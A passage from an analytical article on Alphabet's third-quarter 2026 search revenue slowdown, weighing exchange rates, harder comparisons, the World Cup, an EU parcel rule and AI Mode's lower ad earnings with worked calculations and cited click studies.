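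However, the tournament ran from 11 June to 19 July, so 19 of its 39 days were in the third quarter. The second quarter had more than two-thirds of the matches, and companies probably spent heavily before the opening game to attract subscribers. But the final was in July, as was the match during which search usage reached its all-time high, according to Google.

Some World Cup advertising must therefore also have helped the third quarter, which makes the difference between the quarters smaller. If the tournament added $540 million to search revenue in the second quarter, or one point of growth, and half as much in the third, it would explain only about half a point of the slowdown.

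### Harder comparisons

Ashkenazi's reason is that search revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is compared with a stronger quarter, because search growth began to speed up in the third quarter of 2025. Ashkenazi expects this to make year-over-year comparisons harder for a few quarters.

One way to allow for this is to measure growth over two years. Alphabet does not publish that figure for search, so the last column of this table is calculated from its yearly growth rates.

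| Quarter | Yearly growth | Yearly growth in the same quarter of 2025 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | 10% | 31% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 17% | 12% | 31% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12% | 14.5% | 28% |

For the second quarter, the calculation is 1.17 × 1.12 = 1.31. For the third, it is 1.12 × 1.145 = 1.28.

A harder comparison can explain all of the first slowdown, when yearly growth fell from 19% to 17%, because two-year growth stayed at 31%. It can explain only part of the second, because two-year growth then fell to 28%. If two-year growth had stayed at 31%, yearly growth in the third quarter would have been about 14.4% (1.31 ÷ 1.145 = 1.144). The harder comparison therefore accounts for about 2.6 of the five points, and the other 2.4 are due to causes that arose in 2026.

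This split assumes that two-year growth would normally have stayed the same, which is debatable. A strong year makes the next year's growth slower only if some of the strength was a one-time gain. Google's AI Max advertising tool, released worldwide in September 2025, may have produced such a gain. If advertisers who adopt it spend 3% more, revenue grows faster while they switch. Afterward the extra spending continues, but it no longer adds to growth.

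If search revenue growth had instead sped up for reasons that would keep adding to growth, such as a steady rise in shopping searches, it should have held up against the stronger quarter. The harder comparison would then explain less of the slowdown, and something else would have to explain more than 2.4 points.

### How much could AI Mode explain?

A rough formula for AI Mode's effect combines what its searches earn with how many classic searches they replace:

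revenue lost = AI Mode's share of searches × (share of its searches that replace classic ones − what an AI Mode search earns relative to a classic one)

If three-quarters of AI Mode searches replace classic ones and each earns half as much as a classic search, Google loses a quarter of what all the AI Mode searches would have earned at the classic rate. If only half replace classic searches, revenue from the extra searches exactly offsets the loss on the replaced ones.

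Similarweb estimated AI Mode's share at 6.8% in October. Suppose it averaged 6.8% in the third quarter and 3.4% in the second, in line with Google's earlier statement that AI Mode queries were at least doubling every quarter. The next table shows how much the extra 3.4 percentage points would have added to the slowdown under different assumptions.

| Earnings of an AI Mode search, relative to a classic one | Share of AI Mode searches that replace classic ones | Added to the slowdown |
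|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All | 3.4 points |
| Half | All | 1.7 points |
| Half | Three-quarters | About 0.9 points |
| Half | Half | None |

The figures are probably somewhat too high, because AI Mode's average share over the summer was presumably below its October level and the calculation leaves out its use a year earlier. According to Alphabet, AI Mode had more than 75 million daily users by October 2025. The table also treats every search as equally valuable, but AI Mode would reduce revenue more if it mainly replaced searches for insurance or hotels, and less if it mainly replaced searches that never showed ads.

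Schindler ranked exchange rates as the largest driver. If he is right and they explain one to two points, AI Mode explains less than two. This ranking is Google's own, and the company has an interest in blaming exchange rates rather than its new product. But the first row of the table is unlikely even without the ranking, because Google already earns some money from ads in AI Mode.

AI Mode could therefore have had a noticeable effect without causing most of the slowdown. Librarian Capital (2026), in *Alphabet*, an investment newsletter, goes further and argues that AI searches do make money and that other factors slowed revenue growth. The estimates suggest that other factors mattered more, but they do not rule out that AI Mode contributed, as Schindler said it did.

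### Why the estimates cannot be added

The harder comparison explains about 2.6 percentage points of the slowdown, exchange rates one to two, and AI Mode up to two. These estimates add up to between 3.6 and 6.6 points, before counting the parcel rule or the World Cup, but growth fell by only five. The estimates overlap, and how much of the slowdown is left for AI Mode to explain depends on how one adjusts for the harder comparison.

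| | Harder comparison counted separately | Harder comparison ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in yearly growth | 5 points | 5 points |
| Harder comparison | 2.6 points | none |
| Exchange rates | 1 to 2 points | 1 to 2 points |
| Left for AI Mode, the parcel rule and the World Cup | 0.4 to 1.4 points | 3 to 4 points |

The middle column may understate AI Mode's part in the slowdown, because some of last year's strength may have come from AI Overviews and AI Mode, which Pichai credited at the time with speeding up query growth. If these features gave search a one-time lift in 2025 and no similar lift in 2026, the calculation would attribute the whole difference to a harder comparison, even though it came from how people use AI search.

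The effect of exchange rates also overlaps with that of the year-earlier comparison. A weak dollar added about a percentage point to Alphabet's growth in the third quarter of 2025, which raised the base for measuring growth a year later.

The right-hand column has the opposite problem because it uses the second quarter's 17% as search's normal growth rate. That was unusually fast by the standards of early 2025, when search was growing by 10% to 12%. Using it as the baseline means counting any slower growth as a loss that something in 2026 must have caused.

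The right-hand column is also hard to reconcile with Schindler's ranking if exchange rates explain only one point. AI Mode, the parcel rule and the World Cup would each have to explain less than one point, so together they could not account for the remaining four. Either exchange rates mattered more, or the harder comparison explains part of the fall. The second seems likely, since two-year growth had been steady until the summer.

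### Is AI Mode the only lasting cause?

Forrester claims that every cause except AI Mode will fade. One way to test this is to work out when each cause should stop lowering yearly growth. For example, the EU may never restore its exemption, but the loss should stop lowering yearly growth from the third quarter of 2027, because the quarter a year earlier will also have been without the exemption.

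| Reason | When it should stop lowering yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Exchange rates | About a year after they settle, or sooner if the dollar weakens |
| EU parcel rule | From the third quarter of 2027 |
| World Cup | It no longer adds to growth, but will make the second quarter of 2027 a harder comparison |
| Harder comparisons | From the third quarter of 2027, if they follow the current pattern |
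| AI Mode | When its share stops rising, or its earnings catch up far enough |

AI Mode is the only entry without even a rough date, which supports Forrester's argument. Use of AI Mode is something Google wants to increase, unlike the strength of the dollar or the price of European parcels.

But several of the temporary causes will last for some time. Schindler expects exchange rates to keep slowing search revenue growth in the fourth quarter, according to *谷歌的“大麻烦”*, an article by 赵 (Zhao) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Forrester also writes that AI Mode is the only factor on the list that grows each quarter. But year-over-year comparisons are about to get harder too, because search revenue grew 14.5% in the third quarter of 2025, then 17% and 19% in the next two quarters.

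If two-year growth stays at 28%, yearly growth will fall to about 9% in the fourth quarter of 2026 (1.28 ÷ 1.17 = 1.09) and 8% in the first quarter of 2027 (1.28 ÷ 1.19 = 1.08). It would then recover to about 14% in the third quarter of 2027, when search will be compared with the weak third quarter of 2026. This is an illustration rather than a forecast. But two more quarters of slowing growth would not prove Forrester right, because growth could slow that much even if AI Mode did no further damage.

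The other uncertainty is how long AI Mode will earn less. Zhao reports that Pichai compared the change with Google's move to mobile phones more than a decade ago, when the company concentrated on the product first and revenue followed. That success may not be repeated, but the gap in earnings depends partly on decisions Google can change, such as how many AI Mode answers carry ads. Schindler said the company was extending ads to more queries after encouraging tests.

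AI Mode is therefore the most likely of the five causes to last, but the evidence doesn't show that its lower earnings are as permanent as Forrester's word "structural" suggests. The third quarter of 2027 should provide a better test. By then, the comparison will be easier, the parcel rule will have been in force for more than a year, and only the July 2026 matches of the World Cup will affect the comparison much. If search revenue still grows slowly while AI Mode's share keeps rising, Google will have far fewer temporary reasons to offer.

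## Did revenue per query fall?

According to Forrester, investors and search marketers want to know whether the new way of searching earns Google as much as the old one. Alphabet doesn't publish revenue per query, the obvious measure, but its other figures narrow the range of possible answers.

### What revenue growth alone can show

Search revenue in the third quarter was 1.12 times what it had been a year earlier. If q stands for the growth in queries, the number of queries was 1 + q times what it had been. Dividing one by the other gives the change in revenue per query:

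change in revenue per query = 1.12 ÷ (1 + q) − 1

Revenue per query therefore fell only if queries grew by more than 12%. The next table illustrates this with a hypothetical average revenue of 3 cents per query a year earlier.

| Growth in queries (q) | Revenue per query now | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.20 cents | +6.7% |
| 10% | 3.05 cents | +1.8% |
| 12% | 3.00 cents | 0% |
| 15% | 2.92 cents | −2.6% |
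| 20% | 2.80 cents | −6.7% |

Google has said too little about search volume to show which row is closest. In 2016 it said that it handled trillions of searches a year, which means at least 2 trillion, and in March 2025 it said more than 5 trillion. Growth from 2 to 5 trillion would average about 11% a year. But both numbers are minimums, and much of the growth may have come before 2021, outside the five years that Pichai's record covers. The average is also too close to 12% to be useful, since a small error could change the answer.

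Search revenue growth slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third. Query growth must have sped up between the same two quarters, because the third quarter's rate was the highest in five years. The year-over-year change in revenue per query was therefore lower in the third quarter than in the second, whatever the exact rate of query growth.

| Query growth, second quarter | Query growth, third quarter | Change in revenue per query, second quarter | Change in revenue per query, third quarter |
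|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10% | +7.3% | +1.8% |
| 14% | 16% | +2.6% | −3.4% |

In the first row, revenue per query was still rising in the third quarter, but more slowly, while in the second row it had begun to fall. For any query growth up to about 20%, the growth rate of revenue per query fell by roughly four percentage points or more, if Google counted queries the same way in both quarters.

Exchange rates, rather than how people search, may account for part of that deterioration. If they took one to two points off search revenue growth, they took about as much off the growth of revenue per query.

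### Clicks slowed, but prices did not

Alphabet's quarterly filings (10-Qs) help show where the slowdown came from. In the third quarter, paid clicks rose 8% and cost-per-click rose 4%, according to Rijo. Together these account for the revenue growth, since 1.08 × 1.04 is about 1.12.

Alphabet (2026) gave the same two measures in its filing for the first quarter, and Alphabet (2026) did so again for the second.

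| Quarter of 2026 | Paid clicks | Cost-per-click | The two combined | Reported growth in search revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +13% | +5% | +19% | 19% |
| Second | +13% | +3% | +16% | 17% |
| Third | +8% | +4% | +12% | 12% |

The one-point gap in the second quarter is small enough for rounding to explain.

Search revenue growth slowed twice in 2026, first because price growth slowed and then because click growth did. Between the first and second quarters, price growth fell from 5% to 3% while paid clicks kept growing at 13%. Between the second and third quarters, click growth fell to 8% while price growth rose to 4%. If clicks had kept growing at 13% in the third quarter, search revenue would have grown by about 17.5%, and its growth would not have slowed a second time.

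The nine-month average of 11% growth in paid clicks hides some of this, because it includes the weaker third quarter.

Rounding does not change the conclusion. Before rounding, click growth could have slowed by four to six points, and price growth could have stayed the same or risen by up to two points.

This makes the role of exchange rates harder to understand, since a stronger dollar should have lowered the average price of a click. If exchange rates took one to two points off price growth, something else must have added two to three points. It is also unclear how much exchange rates helped search revenue in the second quarter, because Alphabet said in its first-quarter filing that they had helped but didn't mention them when it explained second-quarter search growth. A smaller boost in the second quarter would mean a smaller swing by the third.

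Losing cheap clicks can raise the average price per click. Suppose Google sells ten clicks, five at $2.00 and five at $0.50. It earns $12.50, or $1.25 per click. If one of the cheap clicks disappears, Google earns $12.00 from nine clicks, and the average rises to $1.33. Cost-per-click has gone up by almost 7%, although no advertiser pays more and Google has lost revenue.

Alphabet lists the mix of countries, devices and products among the things that affect cost-per-click, along with exchange rates. The average may therefore have risen when the Asia-Pacific retailers cut back, if their clicks were cheaper than average. But a retailer's departure also leaves fewer bidders in the auction, which lowers prices, and the published average doesn't show which effect was larger.

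The average is also a poor guide to any single advertiser's costs. Jarboe (2026), in *Google's 10-Q Says CPCs Rose 4%*, contrasts the 4% rise with one advertiser who says that costs tripled. Both can be true because the average covers products as different as insurance and phone cases.

### Did fewer queries lead to a paid click?

Revenue per query is clicks per query multiplied by the price of a click. Paid clicks rose 8%, so clicks per query fell if queries grew by more than 8%. The threshold for a fall in revenue per query is higher, at 12%, because the price of a click also rose.

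| Growth in queries | Clicks per query | Revenue per query |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 8% | Rose | Rose |
| Between 8% and 12% | Fell | Rose, because each click cost more |
| More than 12% | Fell | Fell |

If queries grew by 10%, as in the middle row, each query led to about 2% fewer paid clicks, but revenue per query still rose by about 2%. People outside Google could easily miss this combination.

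Alphabet lists changes in search queries among the influences on paid clicks, and more searches normally bring more ad clicks. In the third quarter, query growth rose to its highest rate in five years, while growth in paid clicks fell to 8% from 13% in the second quarter. The growth rate of clicks per query was therefore lower than in the second quarter, whatever the exact rate of query growth.

AI Mode's share of searches allows a rough guess at the true figures. Suppose AI Mode made up 6.8% of queries in the third quarter, Similarweb's estimate for October, and almost none a year earlier. Suppose also that each classic search led to as many paid clicks as before, and that the price of a click rose 4% everywhere. The result then depends on how many paid clicks an AI Mode query produces.

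| Paid clicks from an AI Mode query, relative to a classic one | Change in clicks per query | Change in revenue per query | Query growth that would fit 8% more clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.8% | About −3% | About 16% |
| Half as many | −3.4% | Close to zero | About 12% |
| Three-quarters as many | −1.7% | About +2% | About 10% |

In the middle row, AI Mode lowers clicks per query by 3.4% and prices rise 4%, so revenue per query is roughly flat.

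The weakest assumption is that classic searches did not change. AI Max was meant to place ads on queries that had none, which would raise paid clicks per classic search, while AI Overviews may satisfy some people before they reach an ad. A 1% change in either direction would turn the flat result into a small rise or a small fall. The estimate therefore suggests that any change in revenue per query was probably small, but it is not evidence that there was no change. It also suggests that AI Mode could have noticeably held down average revenue per query without causing it to fall.

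### What else the click figures include

Google's query count presumably leaves out most activity in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, but its count of paid clicks includes ad clicks in those products. Dividing paid clicks by queries therefore gives only an approximate number of paid clicks per query.

Clicks on search ads may have grown faster or slower than the 8% total. Suppose that search accounts for 90% of paid clicks. If clicks in Gmail, Maps and Play rose 20%, clicks on search ads must have risen only 6.7% to produce the 8% total. If the clicks elsewhere fell 10%, clicks on search ads must have risen 10%. Clicks per search would have fallen if queries grew more than 6.7% in the first case, or more than 10% in the second. The revenue figure also includes products other than search, so the 12% threshold isn't exact either.

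A "paid click" also need not be a literal click, and Alphabet says it revises its counting methods from time to time. If 100 paid clicks brought in $150 and Google began to count ten other actions, such as swiping through product pictures, as paid clicks, the count would rise 10% to 110 and cost-per-click would fall from $1.50 to $1.36, with no change in revenue. New ad formats in AI Mode could make decisions about what to count more common, and a change in method would look like a change in how people respond to ads.

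Cost-per-click also leaves out revenue that does not depend on clicks. Google Network's figures show that such omissions could matter. In the third quarter, the number of ads shown on its partner sites fell 14% and the average price of showing one rose 14%. Together these changes imply that revenue fell about 2%, but Abu-Fadel reports that Network revenue rose 1.4%, and rounding is too small to explain the gap. For search, the combined growth in clicks and cost-per-click closely matched revenue growth in each of the first three quarters of 2026, so the revenue they leave out is either small or growing at a similar rate.

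### Three ways for revenue per query to fall

Even an exact figure for revenue per query would not show whether AI Mode was costing Google money. Three scenarios illustrate this, all starting with 100 classic searches that earn 1 cent each.

| What happens | Queries | Revenue | Revenue per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 cents | 1.00 cents |
| Added: people make 10 extra queries in AI Mode, which earn 0.5 cents each | 110 | 105 cents | 0.95 cents |
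| Displaced: 10 of the searches move to AI Mode and earn 0.5 cents each | 100 | 95 cents | 0.95 cents |
| Split: 10 of the searches become 30 shorter queries that earn the same in total | 120 | 100 cents | 0.83 cents |

Google loses money only when AI Mode replaces classic searches. But revenue per query falls by about 5% whether AI Mode queries add to classic searches or replace them, so readers can't tell from that figure alone whether Google gained or lost 5 cents. The largest fall, 17%, occurs when searches split into several queries, which changes the query count but nothing else for Google or its advertisers.

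Displacement alone would leave the total number of queries unchanged, so it can't by itself explain Google's record query growth. Added and split queries would both raise the total, so the growth doesn't show which of them occurred. Google appears to count every follow-up in AI Mode as a new query. If it does, part of the record could come from splitting.

Average revenue per query can also fall without any involvement from AI, if searches grow faster in countries where each one earns less. Suppose people in one country make 100 searches that earn 4 cents each, and people in a poorer country make 100 that earn 1 cent each. The average is 2.5 cents. If people in the poorer country make 40 more searches, the average drops 10% to 2.25 cents, although total revenue rises 8% and a search in either country earns the same as before. Alphabet lists faster traffic growth in emerging markets among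 the factors that affect its advertising figures.

Several of these changes probably happen at once, and they can mask each other's effects. Suppose Google again starts with 100 searches that earn 1 cent each. Ten move to AI Mode and earn half as much, another ten split into 30 queries that together earn the same amount as before, and people add ten new queries in AI Mode. Google now handles 130 queries and still earns 100 cents, so revenue per query has fallen 23%. Total revenue is unchanged because Google lost 5 cents on the searches that moved to AI Mode and gained 5 cents from the new queries.

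### Which case fits Schindler's remark?

Schindler's remark about AI Mode's lower monetization most naturally means that AI Mode replaced searches that would have earned more, and Southern read it that way.

The context supports this reading. Schindler was listing reasons why search revenue growth had slowed between the second and third quarters. The stronger dollar, the retailers' cuts and the end of World Cup advertising each lowered revenue compared with what it would otherwise have been. AI Mode belongs on the list only if it also lowered revenue, rather than raising it by adding queries or leaving it unchanged by splitting them.

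AI Mode can slow revenue growth by displacing new classic searches, even if people keep making all their old ones. Suppose a company earns 100 cents from 100 searches. The next year people add ten classic searches at 1 cent each, and revenue grows 10%. The year after that they add ten more, but in AI Mode at 0.5 cents each, and revenue grows only 4.5%. Whether AI Mode slowed growth depends on what people would have done without it. If they would have made the last ten searches in classic search, AI Mode cost the company 5 cents. If they would not have made them at all, AI Mode added 5 cents, which was all of that year's revenue growth.

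Schindler may instead have been explaining why revenue grew more slowly than queries. "Lower monetization" explains that in all three cases, because revenue per query falls in each. If so, his remark doesn't show whether Google lost revenue. Executives on a live call don't always distinguish between the two explanations.

Growth in paid clicks slowed from 13% to 8%, which fits AI Mode displacing classic searches better than it fits added queries or split searches. Added queries would have brought some extra clicks on ads, and splitting searches would have left the number of clicks unchanged. But the retailers' withdrawal could also have slowed click growth, as could the harder comparison if clicks had already sped up in the third quarter of 2025. The figures would look much the same if AI Mode had displaced no classic searches and these other causes had been a little stronger.

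The article understates how much Forrester's prediction of a widening gap depends on whether AI Mode adds queries or replaces other searches. If all its queries are extra, query growth can outpace revenue growth for years while Google still earns more each year. The gap threatens revenue only to the extent that AI Mode replaces searches that would have earned more.

Revenue per user would distinguish the three cases because it does not depend on how Google counts queries. If ten people made the original 100 searches, Google earned 10 cents per person. That figure would rise to 10.5 cents if they add queries in AI Mode, fall to 9.5 cents if AI Mode displaces their searches, and stay at 10 cents if their searches split. Google could measure the difference by withholding AI Mode from a random group of users and comparing revenue per user in that group with revenue per user among those who have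 it. It ran a similar comparison for AI Overviews, but published the increase in queries and not the effect on revenue.

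## Why would a search answered by AI earn less?

Schindler told investors that AI Mode earns less than traditional search. Four causes are plausible, and each would lower at least one factor in revenue per query: the share of queries that show ads, the rate at which people click on them, or the price of a click.

| Possible reason | What it would lower | What Google has said |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mode shows fewer ads | Share showing ads | Ads reach only some queries and countries, and Google is extending them |
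| People ask different questions | Share showing ads, price per click | AI Mode queries are about three times as long, but not that advertisers want them less |
| The answer satisfies people before they click | Click rate | Nothing about ad clicks in AI Mode |
| Keywords match long questions poorly | Share showing ads, price per click | AI Max finds queries that advertisers were missing, but not that poor matching holds AI Mode back |

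The first reason is the best established, because Google has confirmed that ads appear in only part of AI Mode. The other three are inferences, although Google has confirmed facts that fit the second and the fourth.

Several modest shortfalls can combine into a large one because the formula multiplies its parts. In the earlier example, a classic search earned 3 cents (20% × 10% × $1.50). If the figures for AI Mode are 15%, 8% and $1.25, an AI Mode search earns 1.5 cents, half as much, even though no single figure is more than a quarter lower.

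### AI Mode shows fewer ads

People began to notice ads in AI Mode's answers in November 2025, about six months after it became available in the United States. Google described the ads as part of its ongoing tests, according to Engadget's *Google is testing ads in AI Mode*. The ads were at the bottom, so users had to scroll past the whole answer to see them. On a classic results page, the best ad positions are above the ranked links.

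Most users outside the United States saw no ads in AI Mode. Adthena, which sells software for monitoring search ads, reported in *Google AI Mode ads* in August 2026 that the ads were running only in the United States, although Google had also named India for the rollout. By then, AI Mode had been available around the world for about ten months.

This could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose that a classic search earns the same everywhere, and that a third of AI Mode searches come from the United States and earn that same amount, while the rest earn nothing. AI Mode would then earn a third as much per query as classic search. American searches probably earn more than average, which would narrow the gap, but many of them also lose their ads when they move to AI Mode, which would widen it.

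The most detailed count of American ads in AI Mode comes from SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking search results. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode ads reach nearly 30% of queries* reports that the company checked AI Mode's answers to 50,032 commercial keywords on 30 June 2026 and found text ads on 29.45% of the answers. Of the answers with ads, 71% had two and the rest had one. A classic results page can have up to four text ads above the ranked links, and more below them.

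| Usual price of a click on the keyword | Share of keywords with text ads in AI Mode |
|---|---|
| Less than $2 | 24% |
| $2 to $10 | 32% |
| $10 or more | 54% |

Ads appeared more often on expensive keywords, so the share of keywords without ads overstates how much revenue Google is missing. But nearly half of the most expensive keywords had no text ad, even though advertisers clearly want those searches. The share of keywords with ads also varied by subject, from 72% for pets to less than 3% for healthcare. Search Engine Land suggests that Google may be more cautious about subjects such as health. If so, part of the shortage of ads is due to Google's policy.

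SE Ranking's 29% covers only commercial searches where text ads could appear, while the roughly 20% of Google searches that show ads at the top of the page is a share of all searches, including those for football scores and the heights of mountains. The two figures therefore don't establish that AI Mode shows more ads. The 29% also comes from a single day and leaves out product listings with pictures. SE Ranking said the real rate may be higher, since AI Mode's results vary from one session to the next.

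### AI Mode attracts different questions

Pichai repeated in October that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches, according to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Abu-Fadel reports that roughly one in five AI Mode queries uses voice, images or documents.

A query's purpose probably affects its value more than its length does. "Which washing machine under $600 is the quietest, and who sells it?" is much longer than "quiet washing machine", but it gives a shop more information about the buyer. People can also ask AI Mode to explain how something works or to summarize a document, and many such questions come long before a purchase or never lead to one. *Paid Search Is Moving Up The Funnel* (Jarboe, 2026) describes AI Mode as moving queries "up-funnel". The funnel is marketers' name for the path from first interest to purchase, with fewer people reaching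 each successive stage.

Advertisers bid less for questions people ask early in their shopping because fewer of those people buy anything. Suppose a shop makes $100 on each washing machine it sells. If one in 25 people who click after searching for a particular model buys it, each click is worth up to $4 to the shop. If only one in 200 people who click after asking why washing machines shake buys one, each click is worth up to 50 cents, and some shops wouldn't bid on that question at all.

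Google has not published the share of AI Mode queries that are commercial, so the size of this effect is unknown. It also affects Google differently than a shortage of ads does. In the next example, a shopping query earns 15 cents in either kind of search, and every other query earns nothing.

| | Shopping queries | Other queries | Total revenue | Revenue per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classic searches | 20 | 80 | $3.00 | 3 cents |
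| 100 AI Mode searches | 10 | 90 | $1.50 | 1.5 cents |

AI Mode could earn half as much per query as classic search even if each question earned the same in both, because the mix of questions could differ. But Google would then lose nothing when questions moved to AI Mode, so a different mix could not have reduced search revenue. If Schindler meant that AI Mode did reduce it, which is the more natural reading, then some questions must earn less in AI Mode than they would have on a results page. A shortage of ads, fewer clicks or poor matching would each have that effect.

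### Do AI answers reduce clicks on ads?

Someone who gets a complete answer may leave without clicking on anything. As many as 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a public website, according to a SparkToro analysis cited by UCLA Anderson Review. But most research on the subject covers AI Overviews rather than AI Mode, and measures clicks on ordinary links, which earn Google nothing.

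*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) covers the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Software installed by the participants recorded the pages they visited, including the results of 68,879 different Google searches. Participants clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to pages with one. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

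The Pew Research Center researchers warn that these figures can't show that the overviews caused the difference. Overviews appear more often when people ask questions, and people might click less after such searches anyway. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. But they collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the searches, so some pages may have changed by then. They also did not report ad clicks separately.

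Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, offer better evidence of cause and effect. They compared search visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German and French versions of the same articles, before and after Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. Google had not yet made overviews standard in Germany or France, so visits to those editions indicate what might have happened without overviews. Search visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others.

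The effect was probably larger on searches that showed an overview, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and many American searches had no overview in 2024.

The strongest study of ad clicks is an experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and randomly assigned them to three groups for two weeks. One group used Google as usual. The second had a browser extension that removed each AI Overview and moved the other results up, and almost nobody noticed the change. The third had to use AI Mode for every search.

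People were randomly assigned to see overviews or not, so differences between the first two groups should be due to the overviews. The table gives the average number of clicks per 100 searches.

| Type of search | Ordinary links, overviews shown | Ordinary links, overviews hidden | Ads, overviews shown | Ads, overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers an overview | 38 | 61 | 2 | 2 |
| Does not trigger an overview | 63 | 66 | 5 | 6 |

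Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary links by 38%, but people clicked on about two ads per 100 searches with or without them. The bottom row is a check on the method. It covers searches where the extension had no overview to hide, and the two groups behaved almost identically. PPC Land reports that a June revision of the paper put the fall in ordinary clicks at 39.8% and again found no change in ad clicks.

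The table also shows that, even with overviews hidden, the kind of search that triggers one led to only two ad clicks per 100 searches, compared with six for other searches. The overviews can't have caused that difference, so it must come from the searches themselves. Searches that trigger overviews made up about 42% of the total but brought in only about a fifth of the ad clicks.

However, the experiment could have missed a loss of ad clicks large enough to matter to Google. The difference between the groups rounds to zero, but it could have been nearly half a click per 100 searches before rounding. A loss of that size, on 42% of searches, would be about 5% of all ad clicks. Chance variation between the groups adds more uncertainty.

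The researchers did not design the experiment to detect such a small change. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), the plan they registered beforehand, discusses the number of people needed to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks. Five points is more than the entire ad click rate on searches with an overview.

Advertisers' own figures suggest a larger difference but are harder to interpret. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) reports how often people clicked on ads for 53 brands that the marketing agency tracks.

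| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ads clicked, searches with an AI Overview | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Share of ads clicked, searches without one | 26.0% | 21.8% |

In February 2026, people were about a quarter less likely to click on an ad if the search had an overview. But the two rows compare different searches, and the experiment shows how misleading that can be. Seer also labeled searches by whether they had an overview in its latest check, and used those labels for every earlier month. So some searches in the top row may not have had an overview in January 2025, when their click rate was even lower.

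The trend doesn't suggest growing damage either. If overviews were drawing more people away from ads, the top row should have fallen, but it rose. However, a click rate counts only ads that appeared, so it leaves out any clicks lost because an overview pushed an ad off the page.

An answer box can even increase ad clicks. *Market or Markets?* (2024) describes a 2016 study by Edelman and Lai of Google's flight-search box, which appeared for some travel queries and not others because of small differences in wording. The box reduced clicks on ordinary links by 55% but increased paid clicks to travel agencies by 65%. It may have pushed the ordinary links down the page while leaving the ads in view.

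People who used the flight box still had to buy a ticket. Similarly, an AI answer can tell someone the height of a mountain, but someone who wants a washing machine must still find a shop. AI answers that satisfy users may therefore reduce Google's revenue least on the searches that advertisers want most. AI Mode could reduce revenue from these searches more if one conversation replaces several searches for the same purchase, each of which would have shown ads.

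The third group in Agarwal and Sen's experiment provides the only direct measurement here of clicking in AI Mode, and it covers ordinary links. That group clicked on 36 links per 100 searches, compared with 52 in the group that used Google as usual. The researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, so the rate would have been lower if they had counted each follow-up separately.

The researchers treat this result as exploratory because many people dropped out of the AI Mode group or found ways around the extension. Those who stayed were less satisfied with Google than people in the other groups, which suggests that fewer clicks don't always mean a better answer. People who choose AI Mode for themselves may also behave differently. For now, the idea that AI Mode's answers reduce ad clicks is a reasonable guess based on what happens to clicks on ordinary links.

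### Do keywords miss long questions?

Advertisers who use keywords also choose how closely a query must match them. The strictest setting, exact match, limits an ad to queries with the same meaning as the keyword. The loosest, broad match, lets Google's software show the ad for related queries too.

Suppose three shops sell hiking boots, and a user asks AI Mode, "My feet hurt on long descents, what should I change?" All three might want this customer, but the question doesn't mention boots. If only one shop uses broad match, and Google's software links the question to boots, that shop has no competitor in the auction and pays the minimum price. If none uses it, Google has no ad to show. Poor matching can therefore lower both the number of ads and the price of a click.

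Schindler said that AI Max reaches queries advertisers had been missing. This confirms that keywords missed some Google searches, but it doesn't show that those misses explain why AI Mode earns less. Kerhoas's study of advertisers' search reports doesn't settle the question either, because those reports may not show AI searches as people typed them.

SE Ranking tested commercial keywords with known click prices, so advertisers were already bidding on them, but only 29% showed a text ad in AI Mode. Poor matching is unlikely to explain the missing ads, since the queries were the keywords themselves. Google must have been holding ads back for some other reason, such as caution during testing. Real AI Mode questions are longer and harder to match, so ads probably appear on less than 29% of them.

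### Why AI Overviews can earn as much as ordinary results

On Alphabet's October 2025 earnings call, Google said that AI Overviews were earning at approximately the same rate as ordinary search results. A year later, it said that AI Mode earns less. Both features answer questions in AI-written text, but their earnings differ mainly because of what surrounds the answer.

An AI Overview leaves the rest of the results page in place. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how ads can appear above an overview, below it and, in some countries, within it. These ads come from advertisers' existing campaigns and go through the existing auction. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that the overview sometimes appears above the ads, where it may draw attention away from them. By contrast, AI Mode removes the results page and its ad positions,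 so Google has to create new ones.

Overviews also appear mostly on searches that carry little advertising. In a test reported in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Google produced an overview for 94.6% of requests for simple explanations but only 17.4% of queries about products on Amazon. In Seer Interactive's data, overviews appeared on 36% of searches for information and 5% of searches by people ready to buy.

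Google's software chooses which searches get an overview, so Google can keep showing an ordinary results page for "car insurance quote". It can't stop users from asking AI Mode the same thing. Google says it shows overviews where they add something useful, and has not said that it takes ad revenue into account.

The meaning of "the same rate" also depends on the comparison. Suppose the average search earns 3 cents, but the kinds of searches that now trigger overviews earned only 1 cent before Google added overviews. If those searches still earn 1 cent, overviews haven't reduced Google's revenue from them, and an executive can fairly say that the rate is the same, even though a typical search with an overview earns a third of the average. Agarwal and Sen's results fit this interpretation, since overviews made no measurable difference to ad clicks on searches where people clicked on few ads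 anyway.

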